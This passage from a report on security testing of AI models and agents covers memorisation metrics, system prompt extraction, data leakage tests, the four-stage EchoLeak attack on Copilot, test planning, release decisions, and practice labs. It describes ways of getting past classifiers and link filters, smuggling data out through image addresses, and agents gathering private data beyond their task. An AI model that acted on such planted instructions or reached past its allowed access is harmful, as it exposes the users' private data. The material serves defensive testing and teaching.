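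exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

Among the billion possible nine-digit numbers, a canary ranked first has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 19.9. A canary the model has learned nothing about will typically rank near the middle, which gives about 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Scores are comparable only between canaries of the same format, since a four-digit number cannot exceed 13.3 bits.

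Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so testers can score a random sample instead. If one sampled number in 1,000 is at least as probable as the canary, the exposure is about 10 bits. A sample of 10,000 can't directly measure exposure above about 13 bits, so Carlini and colleagues estimate higher values by fitting a curve to the sampled probabilities.

A casual user may not see a secret even if its exposure is high. In one of the original experiments, the canary ranked first out of a billion candidates, but the model's most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2. A user who asked for the number would probably have got a wrong one, but an attacker who knew the first few digits or searched systematically could have found it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants canaries in fine-tuning data, therefore separately measures whether the model writes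 out the code.

Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish a sentence and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The testers inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion text sequences. The model showed no sign of memorising the rarest canaries, and even the most frequent reached an exposure of only 10 bits, far too low for the researchers' methods to extract them. In another experiment, two ways of training a model gave almost the same accuracy but very different exposure, so a developer can sometimes reduce memorisation without losing much accuracy.

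### System prompts

When a model prints what appears to be its system prompt, it may have made the text up. A tester who works for the developer can compare the text with the original, or add a random string to the prompt and look for it in the output. An outsider needs other evidence. *Just Ask* (2026) checks whether repeated extractions agree and compares some results with independent sources. xAI has published the prompt for its Grok models, and the text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to it. For the coding agent Claude Code, the comparison text came from the program's software package. Agreement between extractions is weaker evidence than a match with an independent source, because a model can invent the same plausible rule twice.

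Similarity scores can also be misleading. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A false version that tells the agent to refuse each of these steps scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of shared wording, while a correct version in different words scored 27. The researchers therefore also test whether a service running on the recovered prompt behaves like the original.

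Practitioners disagree about whether disclosing a system prompt is a vulnerability in itself. Li and colleagues consider the prompt valuable intellectual property because a competitor could use it to copy a service at almost no cost. The prompt may also describe the agent's tools and safety rules, which would let an attacker practise on a copy. However, xAI's decision to publish its prompts suggests that disclosure need not be dangerous. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) notes that security research mostly treats system prompts as targets, while research on transparency asks what AI companies should publish. Disclosing a prompt that contains no secrets reveals little that is sensitive, and the software should enforce access rules even if everyone can read the prompt.

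The second view is the better basis for design, but a leak can still matter in a particular application. A password in the prompt is a serious finding, while an instruction to be polite is barely worth reporting. For cases in between, Li and colleagues propose measuring how much the recovered text helps a later attack:

adversarial utility = ASR with the recovered prompt − ASR without it.

If planted emails succeed 10% of the time when the attacker doesn't have the prompt and 25% when they do, the leak has added 15 percentage points to the attacker's success rate. If the rate doesn't change, the company can probably spend its time on other problems.

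### Retrieved documents and other users' data

Suppose the email assistant searches a shared drive on behalf of every employee. A tester creates accounts for two fictional employees, Ana and Ben, and a payroll file that only Ana may open. The file contains a marker of eight random letters. The tester then uses Ben's account to ask for the file by name, for a paraphrase of its contents and for a summary of everything the company has written about pay. If the marker appears in a reply, the assistant has leaked the file, because a model would almost never produce that one string out of about 209 billion by chance.

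Ana should make the same requests. If she can't get the marker either, Ben's failure shows only that the search doesn't work. The tester should also check the passages the application retrieved for Ben. If they contain the marker, the permission check has failed, even if the model left the marker out of its reply, and another question might reveal it.

A marker catches only exact copies, and the assistant might paraphrase the payroll file, for example by telling Ben that a certain colleague earns "just over £61,000". The file should therefore also contain a few invented facts, and a person or a model has to check the replies for them.

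Data can leak between users even when no file is involved. To test for this, Ana can type a new marker into a chat and Ben can ask about it in his own session, in case the sessions share memory or cached answers. The tester should also give Ben access to a file, revoke it and repeat the questions, because a search index may still hold a copy with the old permissions.

*AgentLeak* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work together. In one task, the agents book a follow-up appointment for a patient and arrange an insurance check with the billing department. Each scenario lists the private fields in the records and the fields that the task allows the agents to use, with almost ten private fields for each allowed one. The benchmark checks seven channels for leaks, including messages between agents and their shared memory. A diagnosis sent to the billing agent would be a leak even if the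 final answer to the user included only the appointment time.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data without anyone clicking a link. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack, which had four stages and got past three defences. The attacker had no access to Copilot and could only email an employee who used it for ordinary work questions.

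1. The email had to escape a classifier that looked for planted instructions. The attacker worded it as a business request to the human recipient and never addressed Copilot. It also told the reader not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer would not reveal where the instructions came from.
2. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the email and put private data into the address of a link in its answer. A filter removed ordinary external links but missed a format that gives the address separately from the link text. At this point the employee would still have had to click.
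3. The attacker replaced the link with an image, which the chat window tried to load automatically. A browser rule blocked images from unknown websites.
4. The image request therefore went through a Microsoft Teams address that the rule allowed. That service fetched the image from the attacker's server and passed on the private data in the address.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which began work on it in the spring, fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June 2025. Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft knew of no use by criminals. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes such links and embedded images from incoming content, and that companies reportedly gained an option to limit Copilot's use of outside messages.

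A test of only one of these defences could have missed the attack. If the classifier had caught a crude planted email, for instance, the tester would not have found the open route through Teams. To avoid this, testers can also switch off or bypass each defence in a test copy to see what the next one does. They should put a marker in a dummy file and record whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the marker appeared in its answer and whether the marker reached a server they control. The last check is essential because the employee might see only a broken image.

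### What agents collect, and what they send

An agent can also mishandle private data without an attack, for example by opening a user's medical letters when she asked for help with an invoice. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tests for this with 1,182 cases from 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and human resources. It examines what an agent collects while working, whereas most earlier benchmarks look for private data in the agent's answer or in what it sends out. Every agent tested sometimes gathered sensitive information that the task didn't require.

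An agent that reads more data than it needs does less harm than one that sends data to a stranger, and a company may reasonably treat excess reading as a less serious finding. But it makes a later attack worse, because an attacker who plants an instruction in the next document can exploit anything the agent has already read.

In *GapLeak* (2026), a web agent lacks information it needs for its task, so it looks in more sensitive sources that it can reach but has no permission to use. Misleading guidance on a website then gets it to disclose what it found. Instructions to use only the access the task requires, a principle called least privilege, reduced the disclosures but did not stop them, and the agents completed fewer tasks. Removing the access is safer because the agent can't disclose a file it can't open.

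A company can't rely on one published benchmark to check all of this. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, found that every benchmark it examined tests a single place where data can leak, such as a database or the agent's memory. EchoLeak involved several such places. For the email assistant, the tester would have to follow one marker from the shared drive, through the retrieved text and the assistant's notes, to the outbox and the network log.

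## How practitioners plan, run and act on tests

A plan for testing the email assistant begins with a list of everything the assistant can read and do, taken from its actual permissions. The numbers in the plan below are illustrative.

| Part of the assistant | Who can write to it, or where it can send data | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone who knows the address | A stranger plants instructions |
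| Shared drive | Employees, and suppliers whose documents they save | A document contains planted instructions |
| Notes kept between sessions | The assistant itself | A planted rule affects later sessions |
| Sending tool | Any email address | A private file leaves the company |
| Summary window | Any server it loads pictures from | Private text leaves in a picture's address |

The main threat model is an outsider who wants the payroll file and knows an employee's email address and which assistant the company uses. He can send 100 emails before someone blocks him, and he never sees the assistant's replies. A second threat model is an employee who tries to get a colleague's salary by chatting with the assistant. The number of emails belongs in the plan because it determines how low the attack success rate has to be.

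### What the published guides add

Microsoft's red team also starts with what a system can do and where people use it. This was the first of eight lessons it published in January 2025, after testing more than 100 generative AI products. The team found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that automation lets testers cover more risks but doesn't replace human judgement.

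OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into four areas: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure, and behaviour at runtime. For the email assistant, this would mean testing the model alone first, then the system prompt and filters, then the servers and connections, and finally the whole assistant in use.

A newer OWASP manual, released in draft in mid-2026, describes a test in eight phases, from planning to repair. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, summarizes it. In the reconnaissance phase, for example, testers may identify an application's model family from the way it refuses requests. In a later phase, they check whether an attack can outlast the chat session by corrupting the agent's memory or tools. The email plan therefore needs a test in which one email plants a rule in the assistant's notes and the harm occurs the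 next day.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers agents only. It has 12 threat categories, and according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025), each comes with a test set-up, goals, metrics and suggested fixes. Two categories that are easy to overlook are attacks that get around human approval and actions that nobody can trace afterwards. To test the email assistant for the second, someone who didn't run the attack could try to work out from the logs which email caused the leak.

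Teams that have never written a test plan may get more help from AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which includes examples of the documents a test should produce.

### How instructions to testers affect the results

Testers, whether people or AI agents, also need instructions on what to look for. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argued that the term "red teaming" covered very different activities and that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". They offered a list of questions to help teams plan their tests. A follow-up study in November 2026 examined one of the planning choices, how to word the instructions.

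*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not define what counted as harm. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

They then ran an experiment with AI agents as the red teamers. They started with five real sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest instructions named only physical harm, while the most detailed asked for steps to make the poison ricin.

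This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same small open-weight model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its attempts. Across the five open-weight target models, there were 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the replies.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names the risk broadly | 18.3% |
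| Names a narrower type of risk | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines harm | 15.1% |
| Doesn't define harm | 18.7% |

For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. But for psychological harm, it was highest, at 22.7%, when the instructions named one specific harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, naming a more specific physical harm cut the rate from 13.9% to about 5%, probably because words such as "ricin" trigger refusals.

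Feffer and colleagues assigned only the type of harm and the level of detail. Length, examples and definitions largely came with the original instructions, so the result for examples compares just five source texts, which also differed in other ways. The differences in the lower part of the table are therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the large number of attacks.

The study also concludes that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target model. Moving to another type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for moving to another model. But a different harm changes the task as well as the wording, so this comparison is better evidence about the effect of a test's scope than about the effect of its phrasing. The main patterns reappeared when a leading commercial model served as attacker or target. The study didn't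 test human red teamers or planted emails.

It still supports a simple precaution: the team testing the email assistant can write two sets of instructions, one asking for any harm a stranger's email could cause and one asking only for the payroll file, and split the testing time between them. The report should include both sets, because a low number of successful attacks may be due to the instructions rather than the assistant's security.

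### Scanning, manual attacks and repetition

The team sets up a copy of the assistant with a dummy mailbox and a marked payroll file. It runs garak overnight against the complete application, mainly to test for planted instructions and suspicious links. It uses Promptfoo to test the case of the employee who wants salary information, because it can generate attacks from a description of the company's rules.

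For the stranger's email, the team builds its own test in PyRIT or Inspect. It takes 300 emails from LLMail-Inject, the contest dataset described earlier, using different contestants' emails so that they aren't all variations on one idea. The team edits the emails to target the payroll file and runs each one three times, 900 runs in all. A rule checks the outbox after each run. The team also prepares 200 ordinary tasks to measure utility, including some in which the assistant should follow instructions in a document.

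Suppose four emails cause the assistant to send out the file in 5 of the 900 runs. At this stage, the 0.6% success rate matters less than the four emails, which testers can use to decide what to try next. A tester reads the full records and notices that all four emails resemble routine requests from an outside auditor. She spends two days varying the sender, the position of the request and the user's own question, while an adaptive attack makes another 250 attempts.

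The team then runs the best version 100 times, 20 times for each of five ordinary user requests, and restores the mailbox after each run. The attack succeeds 12 times. Ten of those successes occur when the user asks the assistant to deal with anything urgent, so the success rate for that request is 50%, compared with 12% overall. OpenAI warns users of its browser agent about this kind of request, because broad freedom to act makes it easier for planted text to influence the agent.

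One success would have proved that the leak is possible, because the outbox check leaves little room for error. The repetitions show how often it happens and under what conditions. If a model judged the result, a person should read the record before the team accepts the finding. In this plan, such a finding must also recur in at least two of 20 further runs, or the report lists it as unconfirmed.

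### Ranking the findings and deciding on release

| Finding | Successful runs | Consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gets the payroll file sent out | 12 of 100 | Severe and irreversible | No release until fixed |
| A picture address in a summary carries private text to an outside server | 2 of 100 | Severe and irreversible | No release until fixed |
| Planted text keeps an urgent message out of a summary | 25 of 100 | Moderate | Fix within 30 days |
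| An employee obtains the system prompt, which contains no secrets | 70 of 100 | Slight | Record only |

The most frequent finding ranks last because it has almost no consequences. The picture leak is rare, but it blocks the release because an attacker who sent 100 emails would probably succeed at least once.

The repaired assistant may not be safe to release even if it resists 300 further attacks. With no successes in 300 independent runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate still reaches 1.3%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 72% chance of at least one success. The success rate per email would have to be about 0.01% to keep that chance near 1%. To support that claim, the team would need more than 38,000 independent runs without a success, and the claim would apply only to the attacks in the test.

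Withstanding repeated attacks therefore isn't enough to justify releasing an assistant that could send out the payroll file. Under this plan, the assistant can be released only if all 300 attacks fail, it completes at least 90% of the ordinary tasks, and, for each severe finding, a safeguard outside the model prevents the harm even if the model obeys the attacker.

### Fixes outside the model and how to test them

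When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new weakness, OpenAI retrains its model and also uses records of the successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around it. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but any developer can use attack records to improve the safeguards.

**Narrower permissions.** The simplest repair is to stop the assistant from sending files outside the company. To test this, a programmer temporarily replaces the model with a script that attempts every forbidden action: attaching the payroll file to an outside email, sharing a link to it, putting its contents in a calendar invitation and creating a rule that forwards all mail. Every attempt must fail. One run per route is usually enough because the permission check, unlike a language model, returns the same result every time. The test covers only the routes in the script, so the programmer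 should compare them with the assistant's list of tools.

**User confirmation.** The assistant can instead ask the user before it sends anything. OpenAI's browser agent does this for purchases and emails. The team should check that no message is sent until the user clicks to confirm, and that the confirmation window takes the recipient and attachments from the tool call. If the model writes the description in the window, an attacker may be able to make the model describe the payroll file as a meeting agenda.

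The team also has to test the users. Suppose 30 employees each review 20 messages, two of which were caused by an attack. If they approve 15 of the 60 bad messages, user confirmation stops only three quarters of the attacks that reach it. Asking for confirmation less often may help, because people who approve harmless messages all day tend to stop reading them. The employees should know that they are taking part in a trial, even if they don't know which messages are bad.

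One design separates untrusted text from decisions by using two models. The first model reads a stranger's email but has no tools. It passes on only a few fixed fields, such as a date, an amount and a category from a short list. The second model decides what to do based on the user's request and those fields, and never receives the email. The first model can still write a summary for the user, as long as the software doesn't pass that summary to the second model.

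To test the separation, the programmer replaces the first model with a script that returns the most harmful values the fields allow. The script should also try to put a sentence in the date field, which the software must reject. A false value that fits its field can still do damage. If an email contains a bill with a changed account number, the second model may pay the thief, so the software has to check account numbers against a list of known suppliers. The team must also repeat the ordinary tasks, because an agent with this kind of design may complete far fewer of them, as happened with CaMeL.

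### Retesting and regression tests

After the fix, the team reruns the original attack, which may fail only because its wording no longer fits. The team then starts a new adaptive search, assuming that the attacker knows about the fix. If the company has blocked outside attachments, for example, the attacker will try links.

The successful attack then becomes a regression test, which the build system runs after every change to check that the fault hasn't returned. The team saves the email, the state of the mailbox, the user's request and the outbox check. It should use the request about urgent matters, which exposed the fault most often. The attack succeeded in 10 of 20 runs with this request, which gives a confidence interval of about 30% to 70% for its success rate. Even at a rate of 30%, the chance that 20 new runs would all miss the fault is less than 0.1%. A single run would have a 30%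 chance of missing it even at a rate of 70%.

The test needs one version that runs the attack against the whole assistant and another that runs it against a test copy with the permission blocks turned off. The second version lets the team see whether the model itself has become easier to fool, which the blocks would otherwise hide until someone removed them.

NeuralTrust reports that the OWASP manual also pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in live use. For the email assistant, this could be an alert that triggers when it opens a payroll file soon after reading a stranger's message. Testers can then rerun the saved attack to check both the repair and the alert.

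A team should run its full set of tests on each new version of the underlying model, even if it hasn't changed its own code. The model developer's system card, a document describing its tests of the model, can help the team decide where to look first. The most useful cards separate results by the type of agent, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card from February 2026 did all three. In one setting, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts. With additional safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

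Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on outside red teamers, on adaptive attacks against coding, computer and browser agents, and on a live bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting successful attacks. OpenAI's cards gave less detail, at least early in the year. VentureBeat notes that the card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but no success rates by type of agent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added results for GPT-5.6 in August that separated attacks typed into the chat from those that came through tools and outside content.

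OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a good reason to try the newer model in the email assistant, but the company using the assistant still has to run its own tests, because OpenAI's tests don't include the company's mailbox or permissions.

### Safe conduct

A successful attack during a test can cause the harm the team is testing for, so the team should use test accounts, dummy files and passwords that work nowhere else. It should also control the "attacker's" address and block all other outgoing network traffic. Otherwise, an agent that misreads an address could send an attack to a real supplier. If the assistant uses an outside service, such as a travel agency, the team should simulate the service or get the provider's permission.

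The owner's written consent should state which systems the team may attack, when, and who can stop the test. The owner may also need permission from the firm that supplies the model, because the owner's consent doesn't cover the supplier's servers. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models but received no reply, so they left those models out and studied mostly open-weight ones.

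Testing tools can themselves be attacked through the text they read. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 AI agents for penetration testing and found that 10 of them let a hostile target take over the tester's computer. The team should run such tools on a separate machine that holds no real passwords and can reach only the test system.

If the fault lies in a supplier's product, the team should report it privately, with enough detail for the supplier to reproduce it, and agree on a date for publication. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT gave OpenAI 90 days. A supplier may need longer for a fault that requires a redesign, but an open-ended delay leaves other customers at risk without their knowledge. Feffer and colleagues don't publish their attack records but offer them to researchers and the affected developers.

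### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes such a risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This duty falls on the model's developer, and normally not on a company that uses the model to build an email assistant. From a later date, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to protect those systems against attacks, including manipulated inputs. An ordinary email assistant usually isn't classed as high-risk.

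The General Data Protection Regulation matters more for the email assistant because it applies to nearly any organisation in the EU that handles personal data. It requires security measures that match the risk and, where appropriate, a process for testing them regularly, but it doesn't prescribe red teaming. If a real payroll file leaks during a test, the company may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

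## Practice labs, games and courses

People who want to learn security testing can practise on games, deliberately vulnerable applications and contests whose owners invite attacks. Many of these are free, and some require no programming. Most teach people to make an attack work but offer much less practice in planning a test, fixing a fault or writing a report.

### Games against a guarded model

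The easiest place to start is Gandalf, Lakera's password game, which is free and needs no setup. *Hacking Gandalf* (2026), written by a player, describes it as the most approachable introduction to prompt injection they had come across. Players practise direct prompt injection and making a model leak information. Solutions are easy to find online, so learners benefit most if they try each level themselves and then work out why its defence failed.

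Lakera also runs Agent Breaker, a game in which players attack simulated AI applications and can practise tool misuse. It opened in August 2025, according to *Lakera Gandalf*, a beta tester's account. Tensor Trust, the bank account game described earlier, also lets players practise defence. If the game is offline, learners can still study its published attacks and defences.

In the third season of GitHub's free Secure Code Game, players write malicious prompts and then secure the application against them, according to GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security*. This prepares developers better than a password game does. The fourth season covers AI agents.

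### Vulnerable applications to run locally

Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent is a chatbot designed to be easy to attack. Its model repeatedly writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result. Because these steps are all text, a user can try to type a fake step that the model treats as real. Learners can practise this attack and then read the code to see why it worked.

The code is free, but SourcePulse's *damn-vulnerable-llm-agent* says the agent needs GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo to use its tools reliably, so learners have to pay OpenAI for each run. Both models are old, so learners may have to adapt the code to a newer one. A newer model may also resist the attack, so a failed attempt may not be the learner's mistake.

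Damn Vulnerable AI Agent is a separate project with more than 15 agents and 12 categories of weakness, according to Socket's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent*. It runs in Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The standard start command can expose the agents to other computers on the same network, so learners should allow access only from their own machine.

People who don't want to pay for a model can try *Prompt Override*, a free puzzle game in which an open model plays the part of a computer's operating system. Its developers ran it on an Nvidia RTX 2080, a graphics card for home computers.

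### Guided labs

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* come from a course that the company's red team taught at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. The 12 labs are graded from easy to hard. In two, the learner tries to get a model to reveal a password file, and in another two, the learner tries to extract a secret from its system prompt. Five use Crescendo, the multi-turn jailbreak described earlier. In the last three, the learner plants instructions in a mock web page.

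The labs are free, but learners need Docker, Python and a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which charges for use. The simplest version of the labs doesn't track progress, so learners decide for themselves whether an attack worked. In some of the Crescendo labs, learners have to get weapon instructions from the model, but they can practise the same method in Lab 5, where they only have to make it swear about inflation.

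Microsoft also supplies PyRIT notebooks that automate the password-file and Crescendo labs, but not the labs on planted instructions. PyRIT changed substantially in July 2026, so older copies of the notebooks may need an earlier version of PyRIT. The labs are accompanied by a free video series, AI Red Teaming 101, designed so that viewers can start with any episode.

PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, has four free labs on language models. They cover excessive agency, flaws in the functions a model can call, indirect injection, and unsafe output that runs a script in another user's browser. Learners need some knowledge of web security. The accompanying text, *Web LLM attacks*, says that a correctly integrated model can "understand" that it should ignore instructions in a web page or email. The adaptive attacks described earlier show this is too optimistic.

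### One lab from goal to lesson

The target in PortSwigger's lab on excessive agency is an online shop with a support chatbot. The goal is to use the chatbot to delete the account of a customer called Carlos. In this report's terms, the threat model is a visitor who can talk to the chatbot but has no right to manage other people's accounts.

For any such test, PortSwigger recommends identifying all of the model's inputs, finding out which data and functions the model can access, and then looking for weaknesses in them. In this lab, the main input is the chat window. To find the functions, the learner can ask the chatbot what it can do and what information each function needs.

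The learner then chooses a function that might affect an account. Testing it on something harmless first is sensible, because the chatbot's description of it may be wrong. The lab is solved when the account is deleted, regardless of the chatbot's reply.

The chatbot runs on a live model, so its replies vary. PortSwigger warns in *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs*, another of the four labs, that even its tested solutions sometimes need rewording. A learner whose attack works could repeat it ten times and count the successes. The lab doesn't require this count, but a real report would need it.

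Anyone who can talk to a model can, in effect, use every function it has. PortSwigger therefore advises developers to treat those functions as open to the public and to have the application check permissions. Telling the model in the system prompt not to use a function isn't enough. To practise reporting, the learner can write half a page on who could carry out the attack, what the shop would lose, how to fix the fault and how to test the fix. When testing a real shop, the tester would create a dummy customer instead of deleting Carlos.

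### Competitions

Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a public platform for attacking AI models, on 20 October 2026. It opened with a contest in indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios were due every week until 2 November, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Between contests, beginners can use the Arena's practice challenges and earn training certificates. Gray Swan can invite the best participants to help test real systems.

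Contests have become harder for amateurs. The top performer on the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents take more technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. He also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, though he has a reason to be encouraging because his company needs recruits.

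Participants in the Arena also learn some safe conduct. A person must operate every agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving.

Other contests are open only for limited periods. HackAPrompt, whose first contest produced the dataset described earlier, has since run others, and learners should check whether one is open before they plan around it. Gray Swan ran a free five-day jailbreaking contest in 2025 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference. According to Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, the organisers handed out the web address on stickers, so players had to attend. The security company CrowdStrike held a $100,000 contest in September 2026, now closed, in which players attacked agents. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* lists tool poisoning among the techniques.

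### Courses and certificates

*AI Red Team Academy* is a free course with eight modules and more than 60 hours of material, ranging from prompt injection to supply chain attacks. Every module has a Docker lab. Learners should already know some Python, the basics of machine learning and how to use a command line.

Commercial courses vary more in length and format. PentesterLab's *AI Security* has 56 exercises, which start with an undefended model and progress to attacks through tools and between users. Antisyphon Training's *Attacking and Defending AI/LLM Systems* takes eight hours and includes practical challenges. The SANS Institute, a large security training company, teaches penetration testing of AI systems in *SEC536*.

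The Linux Foundation's instructor-led course *Offensive AI Exploits and Security (LFWS320)* teaches students to find, exploit and fix all ten risks in the OWASP list for language models. OWASP reordered that list in August 2026, so buyers may want to ask which edition the course uses.

Antisyphon awards a certificate of completion, which shows an employer that someone took the course but not how well they can test. A good sample report on a practice system would probably show the employer more.

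| Resource | Cost and availability | Background needed | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Free; running in June 2026 | None | Direct injection, leakage |
| Secure Code Game | Free | Some programming | Injection, repairs |
| Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent | Free code, paid model | Python | Injection, tool misuse |
| Microsoft's labs | Free code, paid model; Microsoft still linked to them in June 2026 | Docker, Python | Injection, leakage, automation |
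| PortSwigger's labs | Free; online in September 2025 | Basic web security | Tool misuse, unsafe output |
| Gray Swan's Arena | Relaunched in October 2026 | None for practice, technical skill for contests | Indirect injection |
| *AI Red Team Academy* | Free | Python, Docker, basic machine learning | Broad introduction to attacks |

### What games leave out

A game gives the player a target, a goal and a rule for success. Professional testers have to work these out with the system's owner, and these choices can determine whether a test finds anything important. Players also know that each level has a solution, so they have a reason to keep trying. Testers have to decide when to stop and explain how much a failed attack proves.

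Games also lack real consequences. Revealing Gandalf's password harms nobody, so players don't learn to rank a rare leak of payroll data above a frequent leak of a harmless system prompt. They also don't have to protect real data or stop a test that gets out of control.

Many games don't require players to write a defence, and those that do can reward a useless one. *The Command Paradox* analyses a class contest held in November 2025 among 785 students at IIT Madras, an Indian university. Each student wrote one prompt to protect a code word and another to extract it, both limited to 100 characters. The organisers then ran every attack against every defence on a small OpenAI model. Many of the defences that never leaked the code word told the model to give the same reply to every message. These defences won points, but no company could use such an assistant. Tensor Trust avoids this problem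 because the model must still let the account's owner in.

### What trainees learn

There is little evidence about how well these labs, games and courses work. The studies cited here mostly measured confidence, attitudes or awareness. None tested whether trainees became better at finding weaknesses in an unfamiliar system than people without the training.

The largest gain comes from a class of 12 girls at an American high school in autumn 2025. Heverin's *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom* reports that their average confidence in testing a prompt injection rose from 1.08 to 4.75 over several weeks. The girls tried their prompts on several models and recorded the results. They began with plain requests and later used role-play and other disguises, so they did learn new techniques. But Heverin taught the class himself and had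 no comparison group. By this report's definitions, the girls were also practising jailbreaks, because they were trying to get models to write forbidden code.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 15 university students two challenges with models that keep learning from what users type. Twelve solved the first, which required feeding a model suitable sentences until it could classify products with confidence. Nobody solved the second, which required corrupting a chatbot's training data so that it mistook one product for another. Afterwards, more students than before agreed that such challenges are a good way to learn about machine learning, but the questions did not measure what they had learned. None of the 12 professionals in a separate survey mentioned such challenges as a way to keep up with threats.

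In *Thinking Before Prompting*, Nizamani, Donekal Chandrashekar and Ramakrishnan (2026) asked students to name security concerns about language models before and after a computing course at Virginia Tech. Prompt injection appeared as a new theme in the later answers. The question tested knowledge only in a general way, and students who can name an attack can't necessarily carry it out or stop it.

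Game scores are not a reliable measure of learning either. In the IIT Madras contest, attacks that students copied from each other succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for original attacks. Learners can also have software play for them. Adversa AI, a security company, reports that its AI agent completed all five levels of the Secure Code Game's fourth season without help. Employers should therefore assess applicants by asking them to explain an attack and propose a fix.

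### Sequences for two kinds of learner

A security tester who is new to language models already knows how to agree on a scope and write up a finding, but has to get used to a target that responds differently to the same input. An evening playing Gandalf is enough to show this. PortSwigger's labs come next because they connect language models to familiar web flaws. Microsoft's three labs on planted instructions come after that.

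The tester can then learn to automate testing by scanning a practice model with garak. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is a recent tutorial. Reading 20 replies that garak marked as failures and 20 that it passed will show how far its results can be trusted.

A machine-learning engineer who is new to security will know Python, statistics and random output, but may not be familiar with permissions and attackers' motives. The Secure Code Game is a good start because players finish by repairing the flaw. The engineer should then study SQL injection, access control and malicious scripts on ordinary websites before trying PortSwigger's labs on language models. Microsoft's labs and their PyRIT notebooks will probably be easier after that.

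Both learners can finish by attacking one of the vulnerable agents as if it belonged to a client. Before they begin, they should write down the threat model and the rule for success. They should then repeat any attack that works, fix the fault and test the fix. Finally, a colleague who wasn't involved should try to reproduce the attack from the written report alone, and if the colleague can't, the report needs more work.
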